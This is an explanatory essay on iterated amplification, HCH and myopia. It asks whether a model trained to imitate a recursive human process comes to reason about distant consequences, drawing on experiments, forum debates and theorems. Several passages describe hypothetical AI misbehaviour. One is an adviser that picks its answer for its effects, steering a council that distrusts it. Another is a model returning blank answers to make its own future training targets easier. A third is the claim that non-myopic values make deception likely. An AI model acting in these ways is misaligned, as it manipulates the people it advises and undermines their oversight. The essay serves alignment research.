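# Generalisation in iterated amplification: whether a model trained to imitate a recursive human process learns to reason about consequences

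## The training scheme and the question it raises

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a method for training an AI model on questions so hard that a person can't answer them well or even mark the answers. A person answers each question with help from many copies of the current model. Engineers then train the model to give the same answer without the person or the copies, and repeat both steps with the improved model. Paul Christiano developed the idea. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes it in detail and reports tests on small problems.

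### Questions that nobody can mark

Machine learning needs a training signal, a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. For Go, a short program can supply it by checking who won. For labelling photographs, a person can supply it. Christiano and colleagues focused on tasks where neither method works, which they describe as "beyond human scale", such as economic policy or the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks or take in enough of them to judge how well a machine is doing them.

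Suppose a city asks a model which flood defence it should build first, and the right answer is "The eastern levee". The answer is only three words long, but whether it is right depends on about thirty years of events, including storms, sea-level rise, where people build houses and whether later councils keep the levee in repair.

The city could train a model to copy its best engineer, but the model would only be about as good as the engineer. The city could instead wait to see which defences worked, but it would collect one data point in thirty years. Christiano and colleagues describe the same problem in designing a public transit system, where new data arrive ten years late. Or the city could reward the model for a quick stand-in for a good outcome, such as the council's satisfaction with the advice. Stand-ins tend to fail when a system optimises hard for them. Christiano and colleagues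 warn that a system trained to maximise reported satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate the people who give the ratings. They proposed iterated amplification as a way to get an immediate training signal for questions like the city's without relying on a stand-in.

### Amplification and distillation

Amplification is a slow way of answering a question with help from the current model, M. A human splits the question into parts, gives the parts to copies of M, and works out an answer from their answers. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) writes this combination of a human and a model as Amp(M).

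For the flood question, the human might ask one copy of M how often each district is likely to flood over the next thirty years, another what each defence would cost to build and maintain, and another how similar defences have failed elsewhere. The copies can work one after another, so a later subquestion can depend on an earlier answer. The human then weighs the replies and writes down "The eastern levee". This requires value judgements as well as facts, such as how many flooded houses are as bad as one flooded hospital, or how much damage in 2050 should count compared with damage next winter. There is no outside measure for these judgements, and the standard for a good answer is implicit in how the human divides the question and combines the replies. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will absorb the human's values in the same process that makes it competent.

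In the distillation step, engineers train M to produce Amp(M)'s final answer directly from the question, using a loss function that measures how far M's answer is from Amp(M)'s. The short target is the final answer without the subquestions or reasoning that led to it. For the flood question, it is the three words. M also has to be trained on questions like "How often will the harbour district flood?", because the human will need good answers to them and can split them in turn.

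The cycle then repeats. At first M answers at random, so the human is in effect working alone. M learns the easy answers first. With M's help, the human can then answer slightly harder questions, M learns those answers, and so on, so that M is always training on answers a little better than its own. The advantage in any one round can be small. Christiano and colleagues point out that M still has something to learn if ten copies working together do ten per cent better than a single copy. Human time is scarce, so in practice a second model can learn to play the human's part, or M itself can stand in for the human some of the time.

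The scheme assumes that a person coordinating several copies of M can do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues argue for this by analogy with human organisations, which often outperform their individual members. Their 2018 experiments did not test the assumption, because a hand-coded program, rather than a person, split the questions into subquestions.

The splitting serves only to produce training data. Christiano and colleagues expect the finished model to reach its answers in some other way, perhaps by rules of thumb that treat a problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often inefficient. So the designers specify the question and the answer, but not the computation M performs in between.

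### HCH, the limit of the process

If distillation worked perfectly, M would end up giving exactly the same answers as Amp(M), and further rounds would change nothing. Christiano calls this end point HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has a machine that answers any question just as that person would if they too had the machine. The person is then consulting perfect copies of themselves, who consult further copies, without end.

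Nobody in the tree has to understand the whole problem. In the flood defence example, the person at the top asks about the sea level. A copy answers that question by asking other copies about tide records and melting ice, and far down the tree somebody reads one number off a chart.

HCH is an idealisation that, as Hubinger notes, would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time to reach. It is still useful because it gives people something definite to argue about. Since the tree consists entirely of humans, one can hope that only humans steer it, and in Hubinger's account its safety depends on which humans they are and what policy they follow. Its ability is a separate question. If some problems can be solved only by a flash of insight that no tree of people can reproduce by dividing up the work, HCH will fail at them, and so will a model that imitates it.

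For a question like the city's, though, HCH would involve a great deal of planning: its members would forecast storms and costs for each possible defence, compare the outcomes and choose a defence. M has to match the result of this planning but receives only the final three-word answer.

### Predicting, recommending and steering

The kind of planning at issue is called consequentialist reasoning in this literature. It means choosing an output by predicting what each option would lead to and ranking the options by their results. The term refers to a kind of computation, not to the ethical theory called consequentialism. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a system that does X because it forecasts that X will lead to an outcome Y that it prefers. A chess program that searches many moves ahead forecasts and ranks outcomes in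 this way, but only within the game.

A system can act as if it forecasts the consequences of its actions without doing so. A program that has learned the video game Pong by trial and error may have no model of what happens when the paddle moves and may just repeat whatever won before. Arbital calls such systems pseudoconsequentialist. They do well while their environment stays as it was in training, but when it changes, they behave differently from systems that do forecast consequences.

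When a model gives advice, "choosing an output by its results" could refer to the results of the levee or of the answer. It helps to separate three things such a model might do.

- It might predict consequences: if the city builds the eastern levee first, the harbour district will probably flood twice in the next thirty years.
- It might recommend an action because of its consequences. Here the model compares the forecasts for the various defences and names the one with the least damage.
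- It might choose its own answer for what the answer will cause. Here the model compares the things it could say, and says whichever will bring about some outcome.

Planning ability means being able to work out which actions would bring about a given distant outcome. It combines predicting consequences with recommending actions based on those predictions. A model has a goal of its own if it chooses its answers to bring about some outcome other than matching the training target.

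Recommending and steering can ordinarily produce the same words. But suppose the council distrusts the model and reliably does the opposite of what it advises. A model that recommends on the merits still answers "The eastern levee", while a model that picks its answers for their effects names some other defence, so that the council will build the levee. The second model's goal in this example, fewer floods, is a decent one, but it is using its answer to change the world and is no longer trying to give the answer Amp(M) would give.

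Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), described a case that arises from amplification itself in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*. M's answers help the human, whose own answers become M's later targets. A model that optimised for easy future targets could therefore return a blank whenever the human consulted it. This would make the advice worse but the imitation easier, because M would have to predict only the unaided human rather than the human and itself together. A model that optimised only for matching the current answer would gain nothing by returning a blank.

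### Myopic training and myopic agents

Training does not reward the blank answer for leading to easier targets later. Each round of distillation is myopic training, which scores each answer alone and gives no credit for its effect on later questions or later training. Myopic training does not by definition produce a myopic agent, a system that cares only about its present output, because the term describes only how people score the model.

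An office might pay its clerks for each correctly completed form and nothing for whatever the form leads to. One clerk might care only about the form on the desk while another completes forms correctly to save for a house, but their work and pay would be identical. Similarly, two models that give the same answers to every training question get the same scores, whatever each is trying to achieve. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post that Hubinger co-wrote, says that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but "is not sufficient" for it. The post also acknowledges that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

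As a working definition, Hubinger calls a model myopic if it determines its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, and non-myopic if it determines its output by the output's consequences. Hubinger and his co-author also single out agents that give no weight to future reward. An imitator like this would never imitate badly now to make imitation easier later.

An agent can be myopic under any of these definitions and still predict the future. It may model thirty years of storms and budgets in detail, and use all of it to work out what HCH would say about the levee, but it gives no weight to what happens after it answers.

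### The question as it arose in 2021

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, evhub (2021) sketched a plan for building safe advanced AI with present-day machine learning. The first step was to describe a simple, natural class of agents that could do everything people want from a powerful AI and would never have a reason to deceive anyone. He expected myopic agents to fit this description, and gave the example of one that simulates HCH.

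The commenter TekhneMakre doubted that imitating HCH was a short-sighted task in any sense that mattered, because the imitator has to predict humans in a large assembly that is assumed to answer questions about far-reaching plans correctly. The imitator learns to do this through Amp, which TekhneMakre called "a big spot where generalization (e.g. consequentialist generalization) comes in".

Generalisation is what a model does on inputs that were not in its training data. TekhneMakre's brief remark did not spell out a mechanism, but the flood question illustrates the worry. M trains on many short answers, each of which was right because of what would happen years later. It might store these answers, along with rules of thumb that cover similar cases. Or it might learn a general procedure for forecasting outcomes and ranking options, which it could then apply to questions that no human ever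 split up. Arbital assumes that an AI which imitates a human doing consequentialist reasoning must represent that reasoning somewhere inside itself.

The question is both whether M learns to plan and whether a model that can plan also comes to choose its answers for their consequences. TekhneMakre separated these issues by distinguishing several kinds of myopia, including myopia in training, in thought and in values. A model could be myopic in training, because people score each answer alone, and still reason about distant consequences. It would be non-myopic in values only if it pursued particular distant consequences. TekhneMakre expected non-myopic thought to lead to non-myopic values by default. Hubinger agreed about the default, and agreed that any competitive myopic agent would have to understand long-term reasoning fully, but denied that non-myopic values had to follow.

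## What one round trains and what many rounds build

TekhneMakre suspected that long-range reasoning enters the model through Amp, which supplies the training answers. We can settle part of this with arithmetic, by working out which quantities a round of training adjusts and how far ahead the answers reach after several rounds.

### The loss in a single round

In round n the helpers are copies of the previous round's model, Mₙ₋₁. The engineers draw a question q from some distribution of questions, record the answer Amp(Mₙ₋₁)(q), and adjust the parameters θ of a new model so that its own answer, M(q; θ), comes close to the recorded one. The loss for the round is the expected mismatch:

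Lₙ(θ) = E_q [ ℓ( M(q; θ), Amp(Mₙ₋₁)(q) ) ]

Here E_q is the average over the distribution of questions, and ℓ measures the imitation error on one question. Mₙ is the model whose parameters give the lowest loss, and it becomes the helper in round n + 1.

Suppose the answers are numbers and ℓ is the squared difference. Write T for the recorded answer. The gradient for one question is then

2 (M(q; θ) − T) × ∂M(q; θ)/∂θ

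and training moves the parameters a small step against it. If the model answers 9 and the target is 8, the step brings the model's answer to this question down a little.

T is a constant in this expression because the human and the helpers, which were copies of an older model, produced it before the update. If the engineers let T depend on θ, the gradient would gain a second term, −2 (M(q; θ) − T) × ∂T/∂θ. Training could then reduce the mismatch by changing the helpers so that the target moved towards the model's answer. That term would directly reward the behaviour in evhub's example of the blank answer, where M makes the human easier to predict, and leaving it out removes that reward.

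Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, uses the same device. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) builds each target from two of the network's own estimates. A "stop-gradient" operator makes the software treat one estimate as fixed, and the other comes from a slowly updated copy of the network. Christiano and colleagues did something similar in 2018. They trained their model continuously rather than in separate rounds, and answered the subquestions with a copy whose parameters were averaged over roughly the last 1,000 batches. The model itself learned from stored pairs of questions and answers, so its targets were already fixed when an update used them.

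Each update still affects later rounds. The same parameters answer every question, so an update on one question changes the answers to others, and the human will receive some of those answers as help in round n + 1. The training is myopic because the loss has no term for what the human does with them.

### Ten rounds of path-finding

A street map lets us follow the rounds exactly. The question is always how many streets lie on the shortest route from junction x to junction y. The starting model, M₀, answers 0 if x and y are the same junction, 1 if a street joins them directly, and "infinity" otherwise, where "infinity" means that no route is known.

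Write Dₙ(x, y) for the model's answer after n rounds, and assume that distillation is perfect. One way for the human to split the question is to ask about neighbours. The human finds the junctions one street away from x, asks the model how far each of them is from y, takes the smallest reply and adds 1. For any two different junctions this gives

Dₙ(x, y) = 1 + min over neighbours z of x of Dₙ₋₁(z, y)

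After one round the model correctly gives every distance up to 2, after two rounds up to 3, and after ten rounds up to 11.

The human could ask about midpoints instead. For each junction z in the town, the human asks for the distance from x to z and the distance from z to y, adds them, and keeps the smallest sum:

Dₙ(x, y) = min over all z of [ Dₙ₋₁(x, z) + Dₙ₋₁(z, y) ]

Now the range doubles with every round. For two junctions eight streets apart, the first round gives distances of two streets, the second combines two of these into a distance of four, and the third combines two distances of four into the answer. Asking about neighbours would take seven rounds.

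| Rounds completed | Longest distance known, asking about neighbours | Longest distance known, asking about midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |

In the tenth round the human is still only adding pairs of numbers and picking the smallest sum. Nobody traces a route of 1,024 streets, and the target for such a route is the single number 1,024. The work behind that number would be enormous if people had to do it from scratch. In a town of 2,000 junctions, the human puts 4,000 subquestions to the model for each question, so ten levels of splitting come to 4,000¹⁰ questions at the bottom, or about 10³⁶. M₁₀ gives the answer in one step. (A real person could not go through 2,000 midpoints either, and would need the model to suggest a few good ones.)

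The doubling depends on the choice of training questions. If the engineers trained M only on junctions eight streets apart, it would never learn the distances of 2 and 4 that the human uses to work out a distance of 8. Christiano and colleagues therefore make the designer responsible for choosing a distribution that also covers the subquestions.

Jurgenson, Avner and colleagues proved in *Sub-Goal Trees* (2020) that the midpoint rule finds the shortest path between every pair of N points within about log₂ N rounds. For problems too large for a table, they fit a new function in each round to targets computed from the previous round's function, as in distillation.

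A driver can also use distances to follow a shortest route to y, by always heading for the neighbouring junction closest to y. Anyone who has M₁₀ can therefore plan a route 1,024 streets long, even though no training target contained a route.

M₁₀ itself does not need to search. A town of 2,000 junctions has four million ordered pairs, and a model that had stored one number for each pair would answer every question correctly.

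### One-step targets in reinforcement learning

The neighbour rule is a special case of value iteration, a standard planning algorithm. Value iteration gives every state a value, the best total reward obtainable from it, and repeatedly resets this value to the immediate reward plus the value of the best next state. If every street gives a reward of −1, the value of a junction is minus its distance from y, and the two rules are the same. Temporal-difference learning makes similar updates from experience, usually with a neural network in place of a table. Its target for a state is the reward just received plus the network's own estimate for the next state.

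Each of these targets is computed by looking one step ahead, but after many updates the estimates reflect rewards thousands of steps away. A system that picks the action with the highest estimate will then give up a reward now for a larger one much later. This happens even though each update scores a single estimate and, as in distillation, sends no gradient into the target, because the targets carry information about the distant future and the network learns to reproduce it. So scoring answers one at a time doesn't reward the model for influencing later rounds, but it also doesn't prevent long-range planning from appearing in the answers.

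The analogy only supports a conclusion about planning ability. In reinforcement learning, engineers have the system act on its estimates by choosing the highest-scoring option. Distillation has no such step. M₁₀ outputs an answer, such as that a junction is 1,024 streets away, and a person or another system decides how to act on it.

Trained networks achieve some of the reach that the recurrences predict. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) compares one-step temporal-difference learning with a method that joins two shorter stretches of a route, as the midpoint rule does. In a maze where a simulated humanoid robot may need thousands of steps to reach its goal, one-step learning succeeded in 3% of attempts and the joining method in 79%. On a button-pressing puzzle for a robot arm, the figures were 19% and 97%. Part of the advantage may come just from avoiding long chains of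 one-step updates, since a method that learned distances directly from complete recorded routes also reached 79% in the maze, though only 47% on the puzzle.

An older method based on the midpoint rule scored 2% in the maze and 0% on the puzzle. Searching for the best of many midpoints favours those that the network has wrongly rated as close. Park and colleagues largely avoided this by considering only midpoints on routes that the robot had actually taken. Jeon and Lee also trained each short stretch before the longer stretch that contains it, the same order that rounds of amplification impose. Their method averaged 64 on five of the hardest tasks, compared with 55 for the best earlier method.

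A different problem arises when chance can give the same action different results. *GTRL* (2026) shows that the joining rule then converges to the value of the luckiest route in the data. To address this, it adds one-step targets, which average over what might happen next. Storms and budgets also depend on chance, so if a human combined forecasts by always taking the best recorded case, M would learn to produce forecasts for every levee that are too optimistic, and more rounds would not correct them.

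### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested whether amplification could train a network that never saw a correct answer to the full question. They used five tasks with known solutions so they could check the results. A program stood in for the human and split each question in a fixed way.

| Task | Question | How the program split it | Splits requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k repeats of the same shuffle of 64 items? | Work out half the repeats, then the other half | 7,000 |
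| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable, given 64 definitions that refer to one another? | Look up its definition and evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points containing x? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there and add 1 | 24,000 |
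| Wildcard search | What do the values of a function add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

Permutation powering thus resembles the midpoint rule, and shortest path resembles the neighbour rule. The program could also look up a few basic facts, such as whether a link joins two points, and always received correct answers. A second network learned to copy how the program split questions, and then generated the training data together with M.

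M was a Transformer, the type of network today's language models are based on. Six layers processed the facts of a problem, three more processed the question, and a small additional network produced the answer. Training began with problems of size 8 and moved to a larger size whenever M matched at least 85% of its targets, up to size 64.

M learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a network trained on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues report "at worst a modest slowdown", with somewhat more training steps and about twice the computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 splits from the expert. This saves a great deal of the expert's time, but M still needed a very large number of answers, which the two networks produced themselves.

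The learning curves for permutation powering show the successive rounds. The program could square or cube a permutation without help, so M's targets for these questions quickly became almost perfect. Higher powers followed in order, up to those between 32 and 63. At each level, M was a little less accurate than Amp(M), and Amp(M) was a little less accurate than M had been one level down, because Amp(M) needed several correct subanswers at once.

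Shortest path is the only one of the five tasks that involves planning. It is better evidence than the town example because each problem used a new random network of links, so M could not have stored the distances in advance. M had to work them out from the list of links in a single pass, though how it did so is unknown. The distances were short, since a typical route in a random network of this size, with two outgoing links per point on average, has only about half a dozen steps.

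M also learned to answer which point comes first on the way from x to y, a question closer to a recommendation. To produce a target, the program compared M's current suggestion with an alternative, either another suggestion from M or a random neighbour of x. If both were valid first steps, it queried the distance from each to y and returned the closer one. This is consequentialist reasoning on a very small scale, since the program compares two actions by where they lead. M was trained to give the winner without making the comparison step by step.

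The experiments cannot show whether M had a goal of its own, because a model that wanted the traveller to arrive would have scored the same as one that only reported distances. M's answers had no effect on the network of links, and the researchers did not test a case where the accurate answer differed from the one with the best effects, such as when the city council does the opposite of what a model advises.

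M's answers could influence anything only through its later targets. The program returned a question mark when it received contradictory or useless subanswers, and question marks were so easy to predict that Christiano and colleagues excluded them when measuring accuracy. If M had answered every subquestion with a question mark, many of its later targets would have become question marks too, which is close to the blank-answer case. Training did not settle into this state, as expected with a loss that gives no credit for easier targets. This is weak evidence about M's goals, because a small network whose only input was lists of links had no information about its training with which to plan for easier targets.

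### Expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero

The methods most similar to iterated amplification come from work on board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced one called expert iteration. The "expert" is a tree search, which tries many sequences of moves before choosing one. The "apprentice" is a neural network that learns to predict the expert's choice directly from the position. The improved apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert better in the next round.

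Anthony and colleagues used the board game Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. Their first expert was a search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. An apprentice network trained on its choices won 87 of 162 games against it without any lookahead. When the network guided the search, it won 97% of games against the original expert, whereas doubling the number of simulations without the network won only 56%. Later apprentices comfortably beat the experts from earlier in training.

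Copying a search does not always work this well. Anthony and colleagues mention earlier work on Atari video games in which a network trained on 800,000 of a search's moves still played far worse than the search. They also found that the form of the target matters. They trained one network to predict only the move the search chose, and another to predict the share of simulations that went to each move. The two networks failed to predict the chosen move about equally often, in 47.0% and 47.7% of positions, but the second played better, by about 50 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. Its targets showed which alternatives had been nearly as good. In the flood example, M gets only the name of the winning levee, so it receives less information about the planning behind each answer.

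*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes expert iteration as a form of approximate policy iteration, which repeatedly replaces a policy, or way of acting, with a better one. Expert iteration improves the policy by searching several moves ahead, while simpler versions of policy iteration look only one move ahead.

AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, used the same cycle on a far larger scale. It started from random play and, as DeepMind (2017), the company that built it, put it, "becomes its own teacher". Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give its loss as

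l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The network produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. The first term of the loss trains v to match z, the actual winner of the game. The middle term, the counterpart of distillation, trains p to match π, the move probabilities from a search with 1,600 simulations. The last term discourages large parameters.

Here, too, the network gained much of the search's strength, but not all of it. The final version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. Without lookahead, the network rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Silver and colleagues note that a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent wins three games in four.

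In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), Paul Christiano called AlphaGo Zero a proof of concept for his own approach. He compared M to the network and amplification to the search. As the network improves, so does the search, and the network "chases this moving target". Both schemes move toward a stable end point, which for amplification is HCH.

The comparison fails because the loss for amplification has no equivalent of z, the game's result, which the rules of Go determine regardless of what the network or the search predicted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and a critic of the scheme, argued that this outside check keeps AlphaGo Zero aimed at winning. He imagined a Go-playing network whose moves improve somewhat if it runs for longer. Someone might train a second network to jump straight to the result of a long run, continue from there, and repeat. But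 the original network may stop improving, and without the score of a finished game there would be no way to tell from the procedure that further rounds were making the play worse. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting the human think for an arbitrarily long time. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

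In the comments on Christiano's post, Charlie Steiner made a similar point about Go, that somebody always wins even if both players move at random. Gurkenglas suggested that amplification has an anchor as well, because at the bottom of the tree a human answers with no model to consult. Steiner agreed that this was true when collecting training data, but maintained that a simulated game gives a signal that M lacks. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said that this partly motivated the 2018 experiments.

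Those experiments showed that the process can be stable with no correct answers in the loss. But the program split every question correctly and received true replies to its basic questions, and a city's planners can't count on either. Suppose the human wrongly believes that a bridge on the street map is open. The error would spread into every distance for which the bridge offers a short cut, while the imitation loss could still fall to zero. Someone would have to drive to the bridge to find the error, and the equivalent test for the levee takes thirty years.

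## Whether right answers about the future require reasoning about the future

A driver can look up the distance between any two junctions in the town in a table of four million distances, though the table does no planning. M might likewise name the right levee without working out what each choice would lead to. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this possibility in 2021 in the comments on evhub's plan for building safe advanced AI.

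### A conservation law for planning

Yudkowsky asked how a myopic system could design a nanosystem, a machine built at the scale of molecules. The design is good only if the finished machine keeps having the intended effects for hours or days. He compared the parts of an HCH-like system to transistors, none of which contains a model of the future. In his view, it doesn't matter what the parts are like, because "the actual work and actual problem being solved by the system" involve looking far ahead.

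TekhneMakre read this as "some kind of conservation law", under which an AI whose plans would bring about specifically chosen, far-reaching results must have reasoned about far-reaching results. On this view, dividing the work among short-sighted reasoners doesn't remove that reasoning, because either some of them are not really short-sighted or together they make up one far-sighted reasoner. Yudkowsky replied "Endorsed". Hubinger also agreed with the law but didn't think it affected his proposal.

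John, a speaker in a dialogue in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, makes a similar point. He thinks the problem comes from the difficulty of searching for a plan that works, and that people wrongly locate it in the AI that decides and acts. The problem would then also arise for an oracle, a system that only outputs plans. M is close to an oracle when it advises a city.

Applied to M, the argument needs four premises:

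1. The right answer to some questions depends on what would happen long afterwards.
2. A system that reliably answers such questions correctly must answer differently when the facts that decide the outcome are different.
3. Across a wide range of cases, only reasoning about consequences can make the answers differ in the right way.
4. When M answers a new question alone, any reasoning behind the answer takes place in M.

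If all four are true, a model that reliably gives right answers to new questions about the distant future reasons about consequences.

The flood question satisfies the first premise. But as in the closed-bridge example, M can match its targets perfectly and still be wrong, in this case about storms. The law covers only plans that would succeed, so it gives no reason to think such a model predicts real floods correctly.

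The commenter TurnTrout defended the second premise with the example of a trip to the store. Someone who wants to arrive every time, and knows that one of two roads may be closed, needs a plan that tells them what to do in each case. Similarly, if a surveyor finds that the eastern levee would stand on loose sand, a reliable adviser may have to recommend the northern one instead. Thirty yes-or-no facts of this kind have more than a billion combinations. Hubinger agreed with TurnTrout too, and called the point "orthogonal" to what he means by myopia.

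The third premise is harder to defend. A thermostat also responds differently to different facts, and it doesn't forecast anything.

### What behaviour reveals about a model of the world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) gives some mathematical support for the third premise. It considers agents that accept a goal and act to reach it. If an agent does nearly as well as possible on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals, some with several steps, it must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. Anyone who knows which goals the agent was pursuing can recover this model from its actions.

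An adviser's choices between bets can reveal a forecast. Suppose an adviser must bet on whether the harbour district will flood in at most k of the next 100 winters or in more than k. A good adviser bets on "at most k" when k is large and on "more than k" when k is small. If the adviser switches at about k = 20, its choices are consistent with a flood risk of about 20% per winter. Bets over only ten winters would give a much less precise estimate. Repeating this for every action in every situation would produce a full list of what leads to what, and how often.

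The original proof assumes that the world is finite, that the agent can observe all of it and get from any state to any other, and that the agent never acts at random. City planners can't observe a whole river system, and they may never recover a district lost to the sea. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions to cover partly observed worlds and agents whose choices involve chance, and it needs only goals built from two different subgoals.

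M doesn't pursue goals the way the theorem's agents do, but people can put a goal into a question, as in "What should the city do next to keep the hospital dry until 2055?" If M's answers to many such questions were nearly the best available, M and the people following its advice would together behave like those agents.

Even then, the result is weaker than the third premise. The method recovers the model from the agent's actions alone, so a giant lookup table that produced the same actions would yield the same model. The theorem therefore shows that M's answers contain information about consequences, but does not show whether M reasons to produce them. In the theorem, "world model" means only a set of predictions about what each action leads to. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", since researchers also use it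 for video generators and learned simulators.

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* tries to infer a policy's internal structure from its behaviour. It treats a policy as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states as inputs arrive. The proof first sets a limit on how robust an "unstructured" policy can be, then shows that all policies above this limit have a similar internal feature. This is a step towards establishing the third premise, but a shared feature in a small automaton is much simpler than planning.

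Nobody has proved the general claim. John Wentworth, who posed the question in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), considered one possible counterexample: a system that steers distant parts of the world into a narrow range of states without containing a world model or doing any planning. He accepted that such a system could refute the claim in principle, but expected some apparent counterexamples to work only under very specific conditions. A table of correct answers for one unchanging town is one such case.

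### Stored answers and rules of thumb

The town's distances fit easily on a phone. But suppose the town has 3,000 streets and any ten of them may be closed for repairs. That gives about 10²⁸ possible street maps, each with its own four million distances. No model could store them all, so a model that answers correctly for any list of closures has to use the list to work out the distance. M did something like this in the 2018 shortest-path experiment.

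A commenter on *When does external behaviour imply internal structure?* objected that a table, a set of rules and a world model are all equivalent if they are complex enough. They can produce the same answers, but the table would have to be impossibly large. The post's author replied that testing an agent in enough environments leaves only a couple of structures that could plausibly explain its behaviour.

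Rules of thumb are harder to exclude, because they take up little space and apply to cases that weren't in the training data. "Protect the district with the most people below the high-tide line" would often give the right levee. Christiano and colleagues expected M to rely partly on rules like this.

The difference between a rule of thumb and a plan can also be slight. A deep Q-network uses temporal-difference learning to estimate the future reward from each action, and doesn't search through sequences of moves. A commenter on *Framing approaches to alignment and the hard problem of AI* argued that the estimates still contain "an implicit plan", in which one action looks good now and leads to a situation where another looks good, and so on. The commenter conceded that systems that explicitly model their environment might anticipate consequences better, especially in new circumstances.

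Memorised answers can fail in new circumstances. A driver who has memorised the best turn at each junction will get stuck at a closed bridge, while a driver with a map can work out another route before leaving. More memorised rules would help the first driver, such as "if the bridge is closed, use the ring road", but the ring road may be closed too. Using rules that covered every combination of closures would require much the same computation as finding a route on the map.

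*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* applies this reasoning to hard scientific research, on the scale of the Manhattan Project or curing cancer. People specify such tasks by their outcomes, and the AI has to overcome many obstacles that nobody has met before. The essay concludes that the AI will be "approximately consequentialist", meaning its behaviour will be well described as taking actions to achieve an outcome. But this claim is about the behaviour of an AI that carries a project through to the end. M only has to name a levee, and the builders can ask again if they run into an obstacle later.

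Rules of thumb could explain a model's right answers about the future as long as new questions resemble those in training. This explanation becomes less plausible as questions combine facts in ways that training never covered. There is no exact boundary between the two cases. Researchers have begun to measure what networks compute internally instead of inferring it from their answers.

### The tree and the person who asks

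While the engineers collect training data, all the planning can happen in the tree. TekhneMakre asked how the planning gets there. If each person in the tree reasons about distant consequences, M is imitating a far-sighted reasoner. If no one does, it's unclear where the foresight comes from.

People who follow the midpoint rule can together measure a very long route even though each only adds and compares numbers, which answers the second part. Foresight can therefore come from how the work is arranged, even when no individual has any. This fits TekhneMakre's version of the law, in which short-sighted reasoners may together make up a far-sighted one.

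However, it doesn't keep the planning out of M, because M has no tree to use when it answers a new question alone. The city could keep the human and have Amp(M) answer its questions, but that would only somewhat reduce M's share of the planning. The human would find a distance of 1,024 streets by asking M for distances of 512 streets, which also depend on closures far away.

The commenter Donald Hobson proposed using a computer only for small, well-defined problems and leaving any long-term planning to the people who ask the questions. Engineers who want tiny machines could have the computer try every arrangement of 100 atoms in a one-nanometre box and report which one transmits a turning force best. They could find the smallest working logic gate in the same way, then build a shrunken copy of an existing processor from such gates.

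This can also work in a city if the engineers ask M only how high the water would rise in a given storm and compare the levees themselves. The fourth premise doesn't apply here, because M never has to answer a question about the distant future. But the city then gets no help deciding which levee to build first, which is the question it already couldn't answer well.

Engineers can also put a person's foresight into the training signal. David Lindner described one such method, MONA, on the podcast AXRP (2025). For each step, the agent receives an immediate reward, which is often zero before the outcome is known, plus an approval score based on the overseer's forecast of the step's long-term impact. Training optimises one step at a time. Lindner aimed to prevent bad behaviour that takes several steps, and he acknowledged that an agent can still seek approval by bad means within a single step.

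In training, the agent can rely on the overseer's judgement of what a step will lead to. If it later faces a new situation without the overseer, it has to work out for itself which step deserves approval, and a useful answer again depends on the step's consequences. Likewise, in distillation, people can do the forecasting for every training question, but this doesn't help M with a question they never considered.

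### TekhneMakre's five kinds of myopia

TekhneMakre's full list has five kinds of myopia, and a competent imitator of HCH would clearly have only one of them.

| Kind of myopia | What it means for a model to be myopic in this way | Does a competent imitator of HCH have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training scores only the task in front of it and doesn't directly reward giving up reward now for reward later | Yes |
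| Objective | People can compute its objective without understanding far-reaching consequences | Apparently not, because HCH's answers depend on such understanding |
| Behaviour | Its outputs don't successfully aim at distant results | No, if it is good enough to be useful |
| Thought | It doesn't use an understanding of distant consequences in its reasoning | By default, no |
| Values | It doesn't pursue particular distant consequences | By default, no |

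TekhneMakre claimed that a model whose objective or behaviour is non-myopic will by default be non-myopic in thought, that a model that is non-myopic in thought will by default be non-myopic in values, and that a model with non-myopic values will almost certainly be deceptive. TekhneMakre called exceptions to the two defaults very unnatural but not impossible.

Inferring that a model reasons about the future from its right answers about the future is another application of the conservation law, and the inference is about as strong as the law's third premise. It holds well for a model that handles unfamiliar combinations of facts correctly, but poorly for one that only repeats what it has seen.

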